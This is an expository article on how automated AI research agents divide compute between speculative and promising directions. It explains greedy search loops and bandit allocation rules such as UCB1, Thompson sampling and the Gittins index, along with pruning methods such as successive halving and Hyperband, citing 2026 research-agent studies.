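# Exploration budgets in automated research: dividing compute between speculative and promising directions

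## What an automated research budget buys and how it is divided

In automated research, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code, does the experimental work. The agent thinks of something to try, tries it, reads the result and decides what to try next. Machine learning has been a natural testing ground because its experiments are code and a computer can score the results. An agent can come up with ideas much faster than anyone can pay to test them, so a person or a rule has to divide money and computing time between the line of work that already looks good and unproven lines that might turn out better or worthless. The exploration budget is the share that goes to the unproven lines.

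### One pass through the loop

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a very simple automated research system called *autoresearch* in March 2026. Its agent gets a small language model, the code that trains it, and a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models. The system has three main files. The first contains the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that the human writes in plain English.

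One pass goes like this:

1. The agent looks at the training code and at earlier results, and proposes a change, such as a deeper network or a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model).
2. It edits the training file.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. The scoring code returns one number, validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. Lower is better.
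5. If the number beats the best so far, the change stays. If it doesn't, the agent restores the previous version. Then the loop starts again.

At five minutes each, about 12 experiments can run in an hour and about 100 in a night. Karpathy fixed the time so that experiments stay comparable whatever the agent changes, including the size of the model. Each test therefore uses the same share of the budget, but a change that would improve results only after an hour of training looks like a failure.

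The trade publication VentureBeat reported an overnight run of 126 experiments that lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, described a longer and much better-known run, in which Karpathy left the agent alone for two days while it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes made training 11% faster. The agent found one improvement for every 35 experiments, so even in a run widely considered a success, nearly all of the budget went to testing changes that didn't help.

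Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has since applied the same loop to economic forecasting in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026). In Shin's step 5, a new script becomes the "best" script if it scores better, and otherwise the agent reverts to the old one. Shin calls this rule greedy. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, also class autoresearch as a greedy hill-climber, because it keeps a change only when the score strictly improves. Greedy search always continues from the best result so far and does no deliberate exploring.

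A greedy agent can propose an unusual idea, but the idea gets a single trial against a version of the code that dozens of earlier experiments may have tuned. Unless it beats that version on this trial, the code reverts to what it was. The agent can return to the idea later, but the loop reserves none of the budget for doing so, and in that sense autoresearch has no exploring share.

### The scale in 2026

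Careless division of the budget wastes little when one GPU runs overnight, but it can waste far more at a large AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of the company's own research, reports that in mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model use a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power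 also grew a lot over the same period.

Adding more agents does not add more GPUs. OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities, names compute as one of the limits on progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, new security restrictions on a model called Astra cut the GPU time going to its reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) by 59% in a week. Work on other models quickly rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Running an experiment at such a company therefore means giving up another that would have run on the same chips.

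### Directions, ideas and attempts

Here, an idea is a specific thing to try, such as halving the learning rate late in training. An attempt is one full cycle of implementing an idea, running it and getting a score. A direction is a line of research that can include many attempts, such as a family of methods.

Shin's forecasting experiment shows how attempts, ideas and directions differ in number. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single better one. Shin instructed the agent to look for a way of tuning peLASSO, a statistical method that picks out some of the forecasters and pulls their weights towards equality. Three independent searches made 232, 228 and 201 attempts. Each began with ideas close to the instructions, such as cross-validation, a standard way of choosing settings by testing them on data held back from the fit. As gains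 became harder to find, the searches diverged. One moved to selecting forecasters whose usefulness held up under repeated checks and weighting them by past performance. Another ranked the forecasters and corrected for bias. The third stayed closest to tuning the original method. Together, the searches made 661 attempts and tried a large number of ideas, but they followed perhaps four or five directions, depending on how directions are counted.

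Research directions are hard to count because nothing in the code marks where one ends and the next begins. One person might count a new way of choosing peLASSO's settings as a new direction, while another might count it as one more idea within the old one. Where they draw the line affects every statement about how a budget is divided between directions.

The distinction between an attempt, an idea and a direction matters because a bad score comes from a single attempt. The code may have had a bug, the settings may have been poor, or the idea may have been a weak one within a good direction. One failed attempt is therefore some evidence against the idea and much weaker evidence against the direction.

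Researchers count attempts differently. In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) count each complete session of a coding agent as one attempt, including implementation, experiments and analysis. Running the same plan again counts as a second attempt. Zou and colleagues use a smaller unit, the step, which is one execution of the command that tests the code. Any thinking and editing before the test does not add to the count. A hundred steps is therefore a very different amount of work from a hundred attempts in *PRIMESCIENTIST*.

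### Counting the budget

A research budget can be measured in attempts, GPU-hours, dollars, elapsed time, or tokens, which are the fragments of text that language models read and write and the unit in which companies sell access to the models. Two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very unequal budgets in another.

Yu and colleagues built PrimeScientist, a system that writes and compares research plans before testing any, and ran it against a version of autoresearch. Both had 1.5 million tokens per task. On FIRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents try to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist made an average of 13.33 attempts per task and autoresearch made 27.0. On eight tasks from AutoLab, which mostly ask for faster code, the averages were 10.0 and 17.5. Planning accounts for much of the difference. It took 38% of PrimeScientist's tokens in the team's breakdown,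 and a single round of proposing new plans used between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens. The FIRE-Bench averages may understate the gap, because attempts were also capped at 30 per task and autoresearch hit the cap on four of the twelve tasks.

PrimeScientist's budget was roughly half the size of autoresearch's in attempts, but the two were equal in tokens by design. Over twelve AutoLab searches with each method, PrimeScientist took a mean of 32 minutes and autoresearch 42. The median was 34 minutes for both, so a few slow searches probably account for most of the difference in means. Yu and colleagues did not try to equalise GPU-hours.

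Zou and colleagues gave six research agents, all using the same language model, 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. Average token use per run ranged from 0.93 million, for an agent that evolves a population of programs, to 2.29 million, for one that draws up a batch of ideas and works through each separately. Running time varied much less, from 27.35 to 32.49 hours, probably because most of those hours went to training and testing models, which takes about as long whichever agent requests it.

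It is sensible to measure a research budget in whichever resource runs out first. If each experiment runs code for a few seconds, the tokens used for thinking may well be the main expense, and more planning means noticeably fewer experiments. If each experiment trains a model for hours, an agent can think at length for a small fraction of the total cost. Tokens and compute can both be measured in dollars if their prices are known, but that doesn't help a team that is limited by a deadline or can't get GPUs.

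### Exploring, exploiting and what counts as success

Exploitation means spending on the direction that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means spending on directions of uncertain value to learn about them. In the study of organisations, March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that processes which refine exploitation faster than exploration tend to work in the short run but destroy themselves in the long run.

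The exploring share is the fraction of the budget that goes to exploration. It can describe one moment or a whole run, and the two figures often differ. Suppose a run has 100 attempts. The first 20 all go to unproven directions, and after that one attempt in ten does. The exploring share is 100% for the first 20 attempts, 10% for the other 80, and 28% over the whole run.

The exploring share also depends on whether it is measured in attempts or GPU-hours. If a run gives 80 attempts to its leading direction and 20 to speculative ones, the exploring share is 20% of attempts. But an attempt on the leading direction might take half a GPU-hour, since the code already works, while a speculative one takes three. The leading direction would then use 40 GPU-hours and the speculative ones 60, so the exploring share would be 60% of GPU-hours.

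With these words in place, the allocation problem is short to state. There are several directions and a fixed budget $B$. Attempt number $t$ goes to one of the directions, costs $c_t$ and returns a score $y_t$, and spending stops when the costs add up to $B$. Nobody knows beforehand how good the directions are. Evidence about a direction comes from making attempts on it, and each of those attempts uses up budget that another direction could have had. (Yu and colleagues, who write the problem out formally, also charge the agent for the planning that produces the options in the first place.)

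The statement still lacks a goal. One candidate is the sum of all the scores, $\sum_t y_t$. This fits cases where every attempt has consequences, as when a shop tests page designs on real customers and loses sales on each bad one. The other candidate is the single best score, $\max_t y_t$. This is usually closer to research, where nobody has to use the versions that failed. For example, someone who runs autoresearch overnight wants one good training file in the morning.

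The best way to divide the budget depends on the goal, as a hypothetical case with two directions shows. Every attempt on the steady direction scores 0.6. Each attempt on the risky direction has a one in ten chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.2, for an average of 0.27. The budget covers ten attempts.

| Division of the ten attempts | Expected sum of scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
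| All ten on the steady direction | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| All ten on the risky direction | 2.7 | 0.66 |
| One steady, nine risky | 3.0 | 0.78 |

The risky direction has a much lower average score, so it should get none of the ten attempts if the goal is to maximize the sum of the scores. If the goal is to maximize the best score, the average hardly matters, and the risky direction should get nine attempts. The one steady attempt secures 0.6, and the other nine have a chance of $1 - 0.9^9$, about 61%, of producing at least one score of 0.9.

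The example is easy because it gives the odds. An agent has only the scores from the experiments it has run so far, and with a small budget those can leave it very uncertain about the odds. A direction that succeeds one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and after those failures its record is identical to that of a direction that never succeeds.

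## Bandit rules for repeated choices between directions

A bandit rule uses the scores so far to pick the direction for the next attempt. Such rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines that each have their own payout rate. The gambler doesn't know the rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The problem carries over to research if each machine is a direction, each play an attempt and each payout a score.

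The usual goal of a bandit rule is to maximize the sum of scores, not the single best score. That suits a project whose successes add up, as the 20 improvements from Karpathy's two-day run did.

Suppose there are $K$ directions, and direction $i$ has a true average score $\mu_i$ that nobody knows. The best direction has average $\mu^*$, and the gap $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ is what an attempt on direction $i$ loses on average compared with an attempt on the best one. If $T_i(n)$ is the number of the first $n$ attempts that go to direction $i$, the total expected loss is

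$$R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)].$$

Regret is the expected number of successes lost by not always choosing the best direction. If the best direction succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time, 50 attempts on the weaker one produce a regret of ten successes.

### What one trial is worth

Suppose a safe direction succeeds half the time, and its record is long enough that this rate is certain. A speculative direction has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it is bad and succeeds 10% of the time.

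The first attempt on the speculative direction succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. This is lower than the safe direction's 0.5, so a greedy allocator always chooses the safe direction and collects no evidence about the speculative one.

One trial costs 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19 successes on average. But if it succeeds, the chance that the direction is good rises from 30% to 77%, and its expected success rate rises to 0.64, which is better than the safe direction. Suppose the allocator stays with the speculative direction after a success and goes back to the safe one for good after a failure. Each attempt after the trial then gains 0.31 × (0.64 − 0.5), or about 0.044 successes. Five later attempts gain 0.22 in total, enough to cover the 0.19, and four do not. The trial therefore pays once six or more attempts remain, counting the trial itself. (An allocator that can also change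 its mind after a later failure breaks even slightly sooner, at five.)

With 100 attempts left, the same trial is worth about 4.2 extra successes. Its value changes only because the number of attempts that can use the information changes. This horizon effect is why a speculative idea can be worth trying at the start of a run but not near the end.

How many failures to allow before dropping a direction is a separate decision. An allocator that drops the speculative direction after one failure will discard a good one 20% of the time. Waiting for two failures in a row cuts that to 4%, but the second trial is much harder to justify than the first. After one failure, the chance that the direction is good falls to about 9%, and another trial loses an average of 0.34 successes. Even if that trial showed for certain whether the direction was good, it would be worthwhile only with more than 14 attempts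 left.

This calculation was possible because the example supplied the odds. The rules below work without them.

### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy is probably the simplest rule that explores at all. Someone chooses a small number $\varepsilon$, say 0.1. Then, for every attempt:

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, pick a direction at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. Otherwise, pick the direction with the highest average score so far.
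3. Run the attempt and update that direction's average.

The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule never stops exploring, which is its weakness on a long run. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two directions whose success rates differ by 0.2, half of the random picks go to the worse direction even after thousands of attempts have shown which is worse. This loses about 0.01 successes per attempt, so regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, reaching about 10 successes over 1,000 attempts and 100 over 10,000.

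Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, fixed this by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink. At attempt $n$ they set

$$\varepsilon_n = \min\left\{1, \frac{cK}{d^2 n}\right\},$$

where $d$ is a number no larger than the smallest gap between the best direction and any other, and $c$ is a constant that the user tunes. With two directions, $d = 0.2$ and $c = 5$, the first 250 attempts are all random. The chance of a random pick is then 25% at the 1,000th attempt and 2.5% at the 10,000th.

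In simulations of 100,000 plays on seven sets of machines, Auer and colleagues found that the shrinking version, when well tuned, almost always beat the alternatives. Its performance fell quickly when $c$ was wrong, and no value of $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven sets. It also did badly on some sets with many poor machines, because a random pick is as likely to be the worst machine as the second best. A research team using the rule needs a fair idea of the gaps before it tests anything.

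### Explore-then-commit

Explore-then-commit puts all the exploration at the beginning:

1. Make $m$ attempts on every direction.
2. Compare the averages.
3. Spend everything that remains on the direction with the highest average.

A small $m$ risks committing to the wrong direction, and a large $m$ wastes attempts on a direction that is clearly worse. For two directions with a gap $\Delta$, and scores that vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, the regret over $n$ attempts is at most about

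$$m\Delta + n\Delta\, e^{-m\Delta^2/4}.$$

The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is the cost of committing wrongly, multiplied by a bound on the probability of doing so, which falls exponentially as $m$ grows. For a large enough $n$, the sum is smallest at

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4}{\Delta^2} \ln\frac{n\Delta^2}{4} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a gap of 0.5, the formula gives:

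| Total attempts | Attempts on each direction before committing | Exploring share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 104 | 2% |

A longer run justifies more exploratory attempts, but their number grows much more slowly than the budget, so the share of attempts used for exploration falls sharply. Most research agents today have a budget closer to 100 attempts, and at that size the formula assigns more than half of them to finding out which of two directions is better.

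The formula also requires the gap, which is what exploration is supposed to reveal. If the team sets $m$ from the length of the run alone, it can keep regret to the order of $n^{2/3}$. It does better by alternating between the two directions until the difference in averages is too large to be luck, then committing.

### Why regret can grow with the logarithm

The number of exploratory attempts in the table grows with the logarithm of the budget, as it does for good bandit rules in general. If two directions really differ, the probability that the worse one still looks better after $m$ attempts on each shrinks exponentially in $m$. The damage from a wrong decision is at most proportional to $n$, the length of the run, so the probability of error has to be around $1/n$ to keep the expected damage small. That takes a number of attempts proportional to $\ln n$, and further attempts are mostly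 wasted.

Lai and Robbins (1985) made this exact, in a result that Auer and colleagues restate. Under mild conditions, any rule that does well whatever the true rates are must eventually make at least

$$\frac{\ln n}{D(p_j \,\|\, p^*)}$$

attempts on each worse direction $j$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the payoffs of direction $j$ from those of the best direction. Lai and Robbins also found rules that achieve this minimum. For success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, $D$ is about 0.081, so every tenfold increase in the length of a long run adds about 28 attempts on the worse direction. If the rates are closer together, $D$ is smaller and the cost of telling them apart is larger.

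### UCB1

The rules of Lai and Robbins were hard to compute. Auer and colleagues proved that a much simpler rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), also keeps regret logarithmic, provided scores lie between 0 and 1. Their result holds at every point in the run, not only in the long-run limit.

1. Try every direction once.
2. After $t$ attempts in total, compute for each direction $i$ the index

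$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average score so far and $n_i$ the number of attempts it has had.

3. Make the next attempt on the direction with the highest index, and go back to step 2.

The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It makes the index an optimistic estimate of the true average, which is unlikely to exceed it. A direction can therefore be chosen because it has scored well or because it has had few attempts. In the second case, each further attempt shrinks the bonus, and the rule soon stops choosing that direction unless its scores are good.

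Suppose direction A has had 20 attempts with an average of 0.6, and direction B has had 4 with an average of 0.4. With 24 attempts in total, $2 \ln 24$ is about 6.36.

- A's index is $0.6 + \sqrt{6.36/20} \approx 1.16$.
- B's index is $0.4 + \sqrt{6.36/4} \approx 1.66$.

UCB1 tries B, despite its lower average. If B keeps averaging 0.4, UCB1 tries it eight times in a row before returning to A.

Both indices are above 1, although no score can be. After 24 attempts the bonus still swamps the evidence, and UCB1 behaves almost as if it were giving every direction an equal turn. The guarantee is correspondingly weak on short runs. Auer and colleagues' bound on regret is

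$$8 \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

With two directions and a gap of 0.2, the bound on the loss is about 277 after 1,000 attempts. An allocator that chose the worse direction every time would lose only 200, so the bound is uninformative after so few attempts. After 100,000 attempts, the bound is about 461, while the worst possible loss is 20,000.

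Auer and colleagues also tried a version that scales the bonus to how much each machine's payoffs vary, which makes the bonus at most about 35% as large as the original. This version did substantially better in nearly all their simulations, though they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. A smaller bonus like this seems a more sensible starting point for a research budget of tens or hundreds of attempts.

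### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by drawing at random from what the evidence still allows. When every attempt either succeeds or fails, it goes like this:

1. For each direction, describe the possible success rates by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are 1 plus the number of successes and 1 plus the number of failures. With no attempts yet, the curve is flat and every rate is equally plausible.
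2. Draw one random success rate from each direction's curve.
3. Make the next attempt on the direction with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that direction's successes or failures, and repeat.

A direction with few attempts has a wide curve, so a draw from it is sometimes high enough for the direction to be chosen. As attempts accumulate, the curve narrows around the true rate.

If one direction has 12 successes in 20 attempts and another is untried, the untried one gets the next attempt with probability 41%. If it fails once while the other record stays the same, the probability drops to 18%. After two failures it is 8%, and after five it is 1%. The probability never reaches zero, so a direction that keeps failing is tried less and less often instead of being dropped after a fixed number of failures.

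Many research scores are numbers rather than successes or failures. *Ballad* (2026), a system that divides the work of inventing algorithms among several language models, replaces the Beta curve with one suited to numerical scores whose average and spread are both unknown. The only other change is a warm-up in which every model gets at least one turn. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) keeps the Beta curve but updates it with weighted evidence for and against each hypothesis, to guard against overcommitting to early winners whose scores were partly luck.

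### The Gittins index and settling for the worse option

None of these rules is exactly optimal, but an exactly optimal rule exists for the version of the problem where the run has no fixed end, the options are independent, and each attempt counts for a constant fraction less than the one before. The same mathematics applies if every attempt counts equally but the project may be cancelled at any time with a fixed probability.

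The optimal rule gives each direction a number, the Gittins index, and always chooses the direction with the highest. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) describes the index as the expected immediate reward plus an upward adjustment, which reflects how uncertain the direction's prospects are and how far trying it could resolve that uncertainty. Equivalently, the index is the smallest guaranteed payoff per attempt that would make someone give up the direction. Each direction's index is calculated from its own record alone, which turns one enormous problem into several smaller ones.

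Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that an optimal rule may never find the best option. He considered a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of several prices, and who learns about a price only by charging it. A seller who discounts future income and follows the optimal rule can still settle on a worse price forever.

An optimal allocator can permanently abandon a good direction, as the safe and speculative directions from earlier show. If each attempt counts for 10% less than the one before, all future attempts together are worth nine present ones. The first trial of the speculative direction is worthwhile because it gives up 0.19 now and gains about 0.40 later. If it fails, the chance that the direction is good falls to about 9%, and a second trial would give up 0.34. Knowing for certain whether the direction is good would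 be worth 0.087 × 0.3 × 9, or about 0.23, which is the most a second trial could gain. The optimal allocator therefore goes back to the safe direction. It then learns nothing new about the speculative one, so its estimate never changes and it never returns. A good direction is abandoned this way at least 20% of the time.

The allocator has made no mistake here, because the distant future counts for too little to justify learning more. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a much more general class of problems. UCB1 behaves differently because it does not discount. The $\ln t$ in its bonus keeps growing, so a direction that goes untried for long enough always gets another attempt.

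How steeply to discount future results is therefore a choice for anyone who funds research. A team under pressure to show results each week discounts steeply, even if it never sets an explicit rate, and should expect to abandon some good directions permanently.

### Bandit rules in research agents

*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes perhaps the cleanest use of Thompson sampling over research directions. The system improves recommender models, which predict what a user will want next. Human experts write a list of directions, such as regularisation, model depth or the learning-rate schedule. Thompson sampling picks a direction from the list, and a language model decides exactly what to change and writes the code. An attempt counts as a success if it at least matches the best model so far and beats the average of the attempts running alongside it.

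Ling and colleagues then changed only how directions were chosen, keeping the computing budget the same. They measured how often the item a user chose next was among the model's top ten suggestions, averaged over four datasets. Thompson sampling reached 0.637, compared with 0.589 when the language model chose the direction from the written history and 0.574 when the choice was random. The language model gained little over random choice, perhaps because a simple formula is better at keeping an accurate tally of many noisy results.

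Other comparisons are less clearly favorable to bandit rules. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, treated ten parallel runs of the same search as the options and divided 512 model calls among them. One task was to place 11 points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. With a small open model, Thompson sampling averaged 0.87 of the best published result and UCB 0.85, while random allocation and strict turn-taking both averaged 0.72. But the standard error on the Thompson figure was 0.17, larger than its 0.15 lead over random allocation and turn-taking. On another geometric task, with a different model, turn-taking averaged 0.95 and Thompson sampling 0.86.

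*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) replayed recorded experiments on recommender models and let five policies choose up to 20 of them. The bandit policy used Thompson sampling to choose the type of experiment: reproducing a published method, following up an earlier result, or combining several. No policy led consistently across the four sets of experiments. On the largest set, with 348 experiments, the bandit's best model averaged 0.7825, compared with 0.7823 for random choice.

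In *Idea Search*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a UCB-style index to choose which idea a coding agent should try next on a problem in cell biology. In their main comparison, the index and random choice both scored 0.697. Quadrupling the exploration bonus lowered the average from 0.712 to 0.703, a difference small enough to be chance over five trials.

The theory gives a reason to expect such mixed results. With 20 attempts, or a few hundred spread over dozens of ideas, a bandit rule has barely finished its initial sampling of the options. It has a better chance of beating random choice when there are few directions, their payoffs differ widely and the run is long.

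### Assumptions that research breaks

Bandit theory mostly assumes that each option's average payoff stays fixed, but a research direction's payoff changes as people work on it. The easy improvements get used up, so a direction with an excellent record may yield little more. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the value of each direction on their list may shift whenever the current best model changes. One remedy is to give recent results more weight. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) do this in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* when choosing which of 16 AI researchers works next.

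The rules also treat directions as unrelated. In practice, two directions may rest on the same assumption about why a model fails, and a bad result for one is then evidence against the other. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's guarantee holds even when payoffs are dependent across machines, but the rule doesn't use the connection, so it can spend compute learning the same thing twice. The Gittins index loses its guarantee of optimality, because it is optimal only if an attempt on one direction reveals nothing about the others. It can also stop being optimal when switching takes extra work, for instance when an agent has to rebuild its code and context before it can return to an old direction.

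Finally, the gambler can see all the machines from the start, whereas research produces new directions as it goes, often by branching from old ones. In the *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* replay, an experiment that combined earlier methods became available only after a policy had selected all of its ingredients. The largest set contained 83 such combinations, and none of the 15 runs on it selected any. Under a bandit rule, an attempt's value depends only on its score, so it gets no credit for making a better experiment available.

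New directions also make it harder to try everything once, as UCB1 requires. Liu and colleagues' 16 researchers each took one turn before the formula began choosing, which used a fifth of the 80 turns available. If agents propose directions faster than the budget can test them, UCB1 never finishes this first step and never starts choosing by formula.

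## Searching for the best single result by cutting weak directions

When only the best score counts, a direction with a lower average can deserve most of the attempts, as the example of the steady and risky directions showed. The same goal makes it attractive to prune directions, which means stopping them early and giving their remaining budget to others.

### Why erratic directions can be better

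Suppose scores from two directions follow bell curves. Direction A has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while direction B has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If each gets one attempt, A scores higher about 84% of the time.

The expected best of $n$ attempts on a direction is $\mu + \sigma e_n$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its results and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. B's mean is 0.10 lower than A's, but its standard deviation is 0.08 higher, so B has the higher expected best once $e_n$ exceeds 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. This happens at the sixth attempt, since $e_n$ is 1.16 for five attempts and 1.27 for six.

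| Attempts | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.585 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| 20 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.751 |

A team should choose A if it has enough compute for three attempts and B if it has enough for 20. The advantage grows slowly beyond 20 attempts. Going from 20 to 100 raises B's expected best result by only 0.064.

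All this assumes that B's high scores reflect good work. If they come from noisy scoring, the highest score is mostly the luckiest one.

### Simple regret and extreme regret

The regret that UCB1 keeps low adds up losses over the whole run. Two other definitions fit a search for a winner better.

In best-arm identification, the aim is to finish the exploration by naming the direction with the highest average. This suits a team that plans to test several directions briefly and then put all its effort into one. The measure of failure is simple regret,

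$$r_n = \mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{J_n}],$$

where $J_n$ is the direction the team picks after $n$ attempts. If the best direction averages 0.60 and the team picks one that averages 0.55, the loss is 0.05, however many attempts it spent on hopeless directions along the way.

A rule that does well on ordinary regret can do poorly on simple regret. UCB1 gives the weaker of two directions a number of attempts proportional to $\ln n$. This limits the regret from trying it but also the evidence that it is weaker, so the chance of picking the wrong winner falls only as a power of $n$. With equal attempts on both, as in the first stage of explore-then-commit, that chance falls exponentially.

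The other definition concerns the best score rather than the best average. Cicirello and Smith introduced this problem in 2005 under the name of the max k-armed bandit. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, defined extreme regret as

$$\max_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{k,t}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,t}\Big],$$

where $X_{k,t}$ is the score that direction $k$ would give at attempt $t$, and $I_t$ is the direction the rule chooses. The first term is the expected best score from putting all $n$ attempts into the most suitable direction. The second is the expected best score under the rule. With 20 attempts, putting everything into A has an ordinary regret of zero and an extreme regret of 0.05. Putting everything into B has an ordinary regret of 2.0 and an extreme regret of zero.

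Comparing directions by their best score so far unfairly favors those with more attempts, because they have had more chances at a high score. The expected best score on B is 0.62 after five attempts and 0.72 after 50. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) proposes QoMax, which divides each direction's scores into batches of equal size, takes the maximum of each batch, and compares directions by a quantile of those maxima, such as the median.

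*Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows that the problem partly reduces to the ordinary bandit problem. Intuitively, if an attempt counts as a success only when it clears a high bar, say 0.65, then B succeeds 6.7% of the time and A 0.6%, so an ordinary bandit rule would come to favour B. Ling and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling worked somewhat like this, since it counted an attempt as a success only if it matched the best model so far.

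The guarantees in this field rest on strong assumptions. *Max K-armed bandit* assumes heavy-tailed scores, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) makes the usual assumption that one direction dominates the others in the long run. Many research scores have a ceiling, such as 100% accuracy, and 20 attempts are far from the long run, so the definitions are probably more useful to a research team than the algorithms.

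### Successive halving

Successive halving divides the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining directions after each round. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar used it in 2016 to choose settings for machine-learning models.

With 16 directions and 64 units of budget, there are four rounds of 16 units. A unit could be one attempt or one GPU-hour.

| Round | Directions remaining | Units for each | Total for each survivor |
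|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

At the end, the better of the two finalists wins. Successive halving gives each finalist 15 units, compared with the four that every direction would have received under an equal division. The two finalists use 30 of the 64 units, while the eight directions dropped first use only eight in total.

The method suits directions that are easy to tell apart. A very bad direction usually looks bad after one unit, so testing it further would be a waste. Two good directions may need many more units before they can be told apart, and they get those units because the method has cut the others.

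### When the winner starts slowly

A direction can also score poorly at first because it needs more budget to produce good results. Suppose direction A scores 0.60 from the start and never improves. Direction B starts at 0.30 and gains 0.05 with each unit of budget until it reaches 0.90, after 12 units. B matches A's score after six units. If a team has to choose between them before then, it keeps A and discards B, even though B would have ended with the higher score.

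In the schedule above, the first two cuts come after one and three units, when B scores 0.35 and 0.45. B survives each cut only if at least half of the remaining directions score lower. By the third cut, after seven units, B has reached 0.65 and is ahead of A.

Ranking directions by their average score makes the problem worse. B's average includes its poor early results, so it doesn't reach 0.60 until the 11th unit. If a direction improves with work, its latest or best score is a better basis for deciding whether to cut it.

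Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, is a hedge against cutting too hard. It runs successive halving several times, with a different balance each time between the number of directions and the budget each one gets before the first cut. A small version might use three runs of 64 units:

| Directions at the start | Units for each survivor | First cut |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1, then 2, 4 and 8 | After 1 unit |
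| 8 | 4, then 8 for the best four | After 4 units |
| 4 | 16 | None |

The last run is long enough for B to reach 0.90, but it has room for only four of the 16 directions. If Hyperband picks them at random, B is among them a quarter of the time. Because Hyperband splits its budget across severities, the one that best suits the problem gets only a third of the total. Hyperband is therefore most useful to a team that has little idea how long its directions must run before the good ones stand out. A team that knows its directions need at least six units each can cut later instead.

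### What is provable about directions that improve

In 2016, Hoda Heidari and colleagues set out the theory of the improving bandit, a problem in which each direction's score rises with the number of attempts it has had. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) gives choosing a research area as one example.

Without further assumptions, no rule can guarantee much. Blum and Ravichandran describe a case where every direction but one always scores zero. The exception scores zero until it has received half the budget, and then scores one. Before that point, it looks the same as the others.

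The theory therefore assumes diminishing returns: each attempt on a direction improves the score by no more than the previous attempt did. In the example, two units each on A and B are enough to show that A has stopped improving, and under this assumption it can never start again. B is still gaining 0.05 per unit and might continue to do so, which justifies keeping B under a rule that uses the rate of improvement as well as the score.

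Heidari and colleagues found rules whose average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, because every bounded curve eventually levels off. The guarantees are much weaker when the budget is fixed and the curves may still be rising at the end. Vishakha Patil and colleagues showed in 2023 that a rule that chooses among $k$ directions without randomness can guarantee only about $1/k$ of the total that the best direction would have produced.

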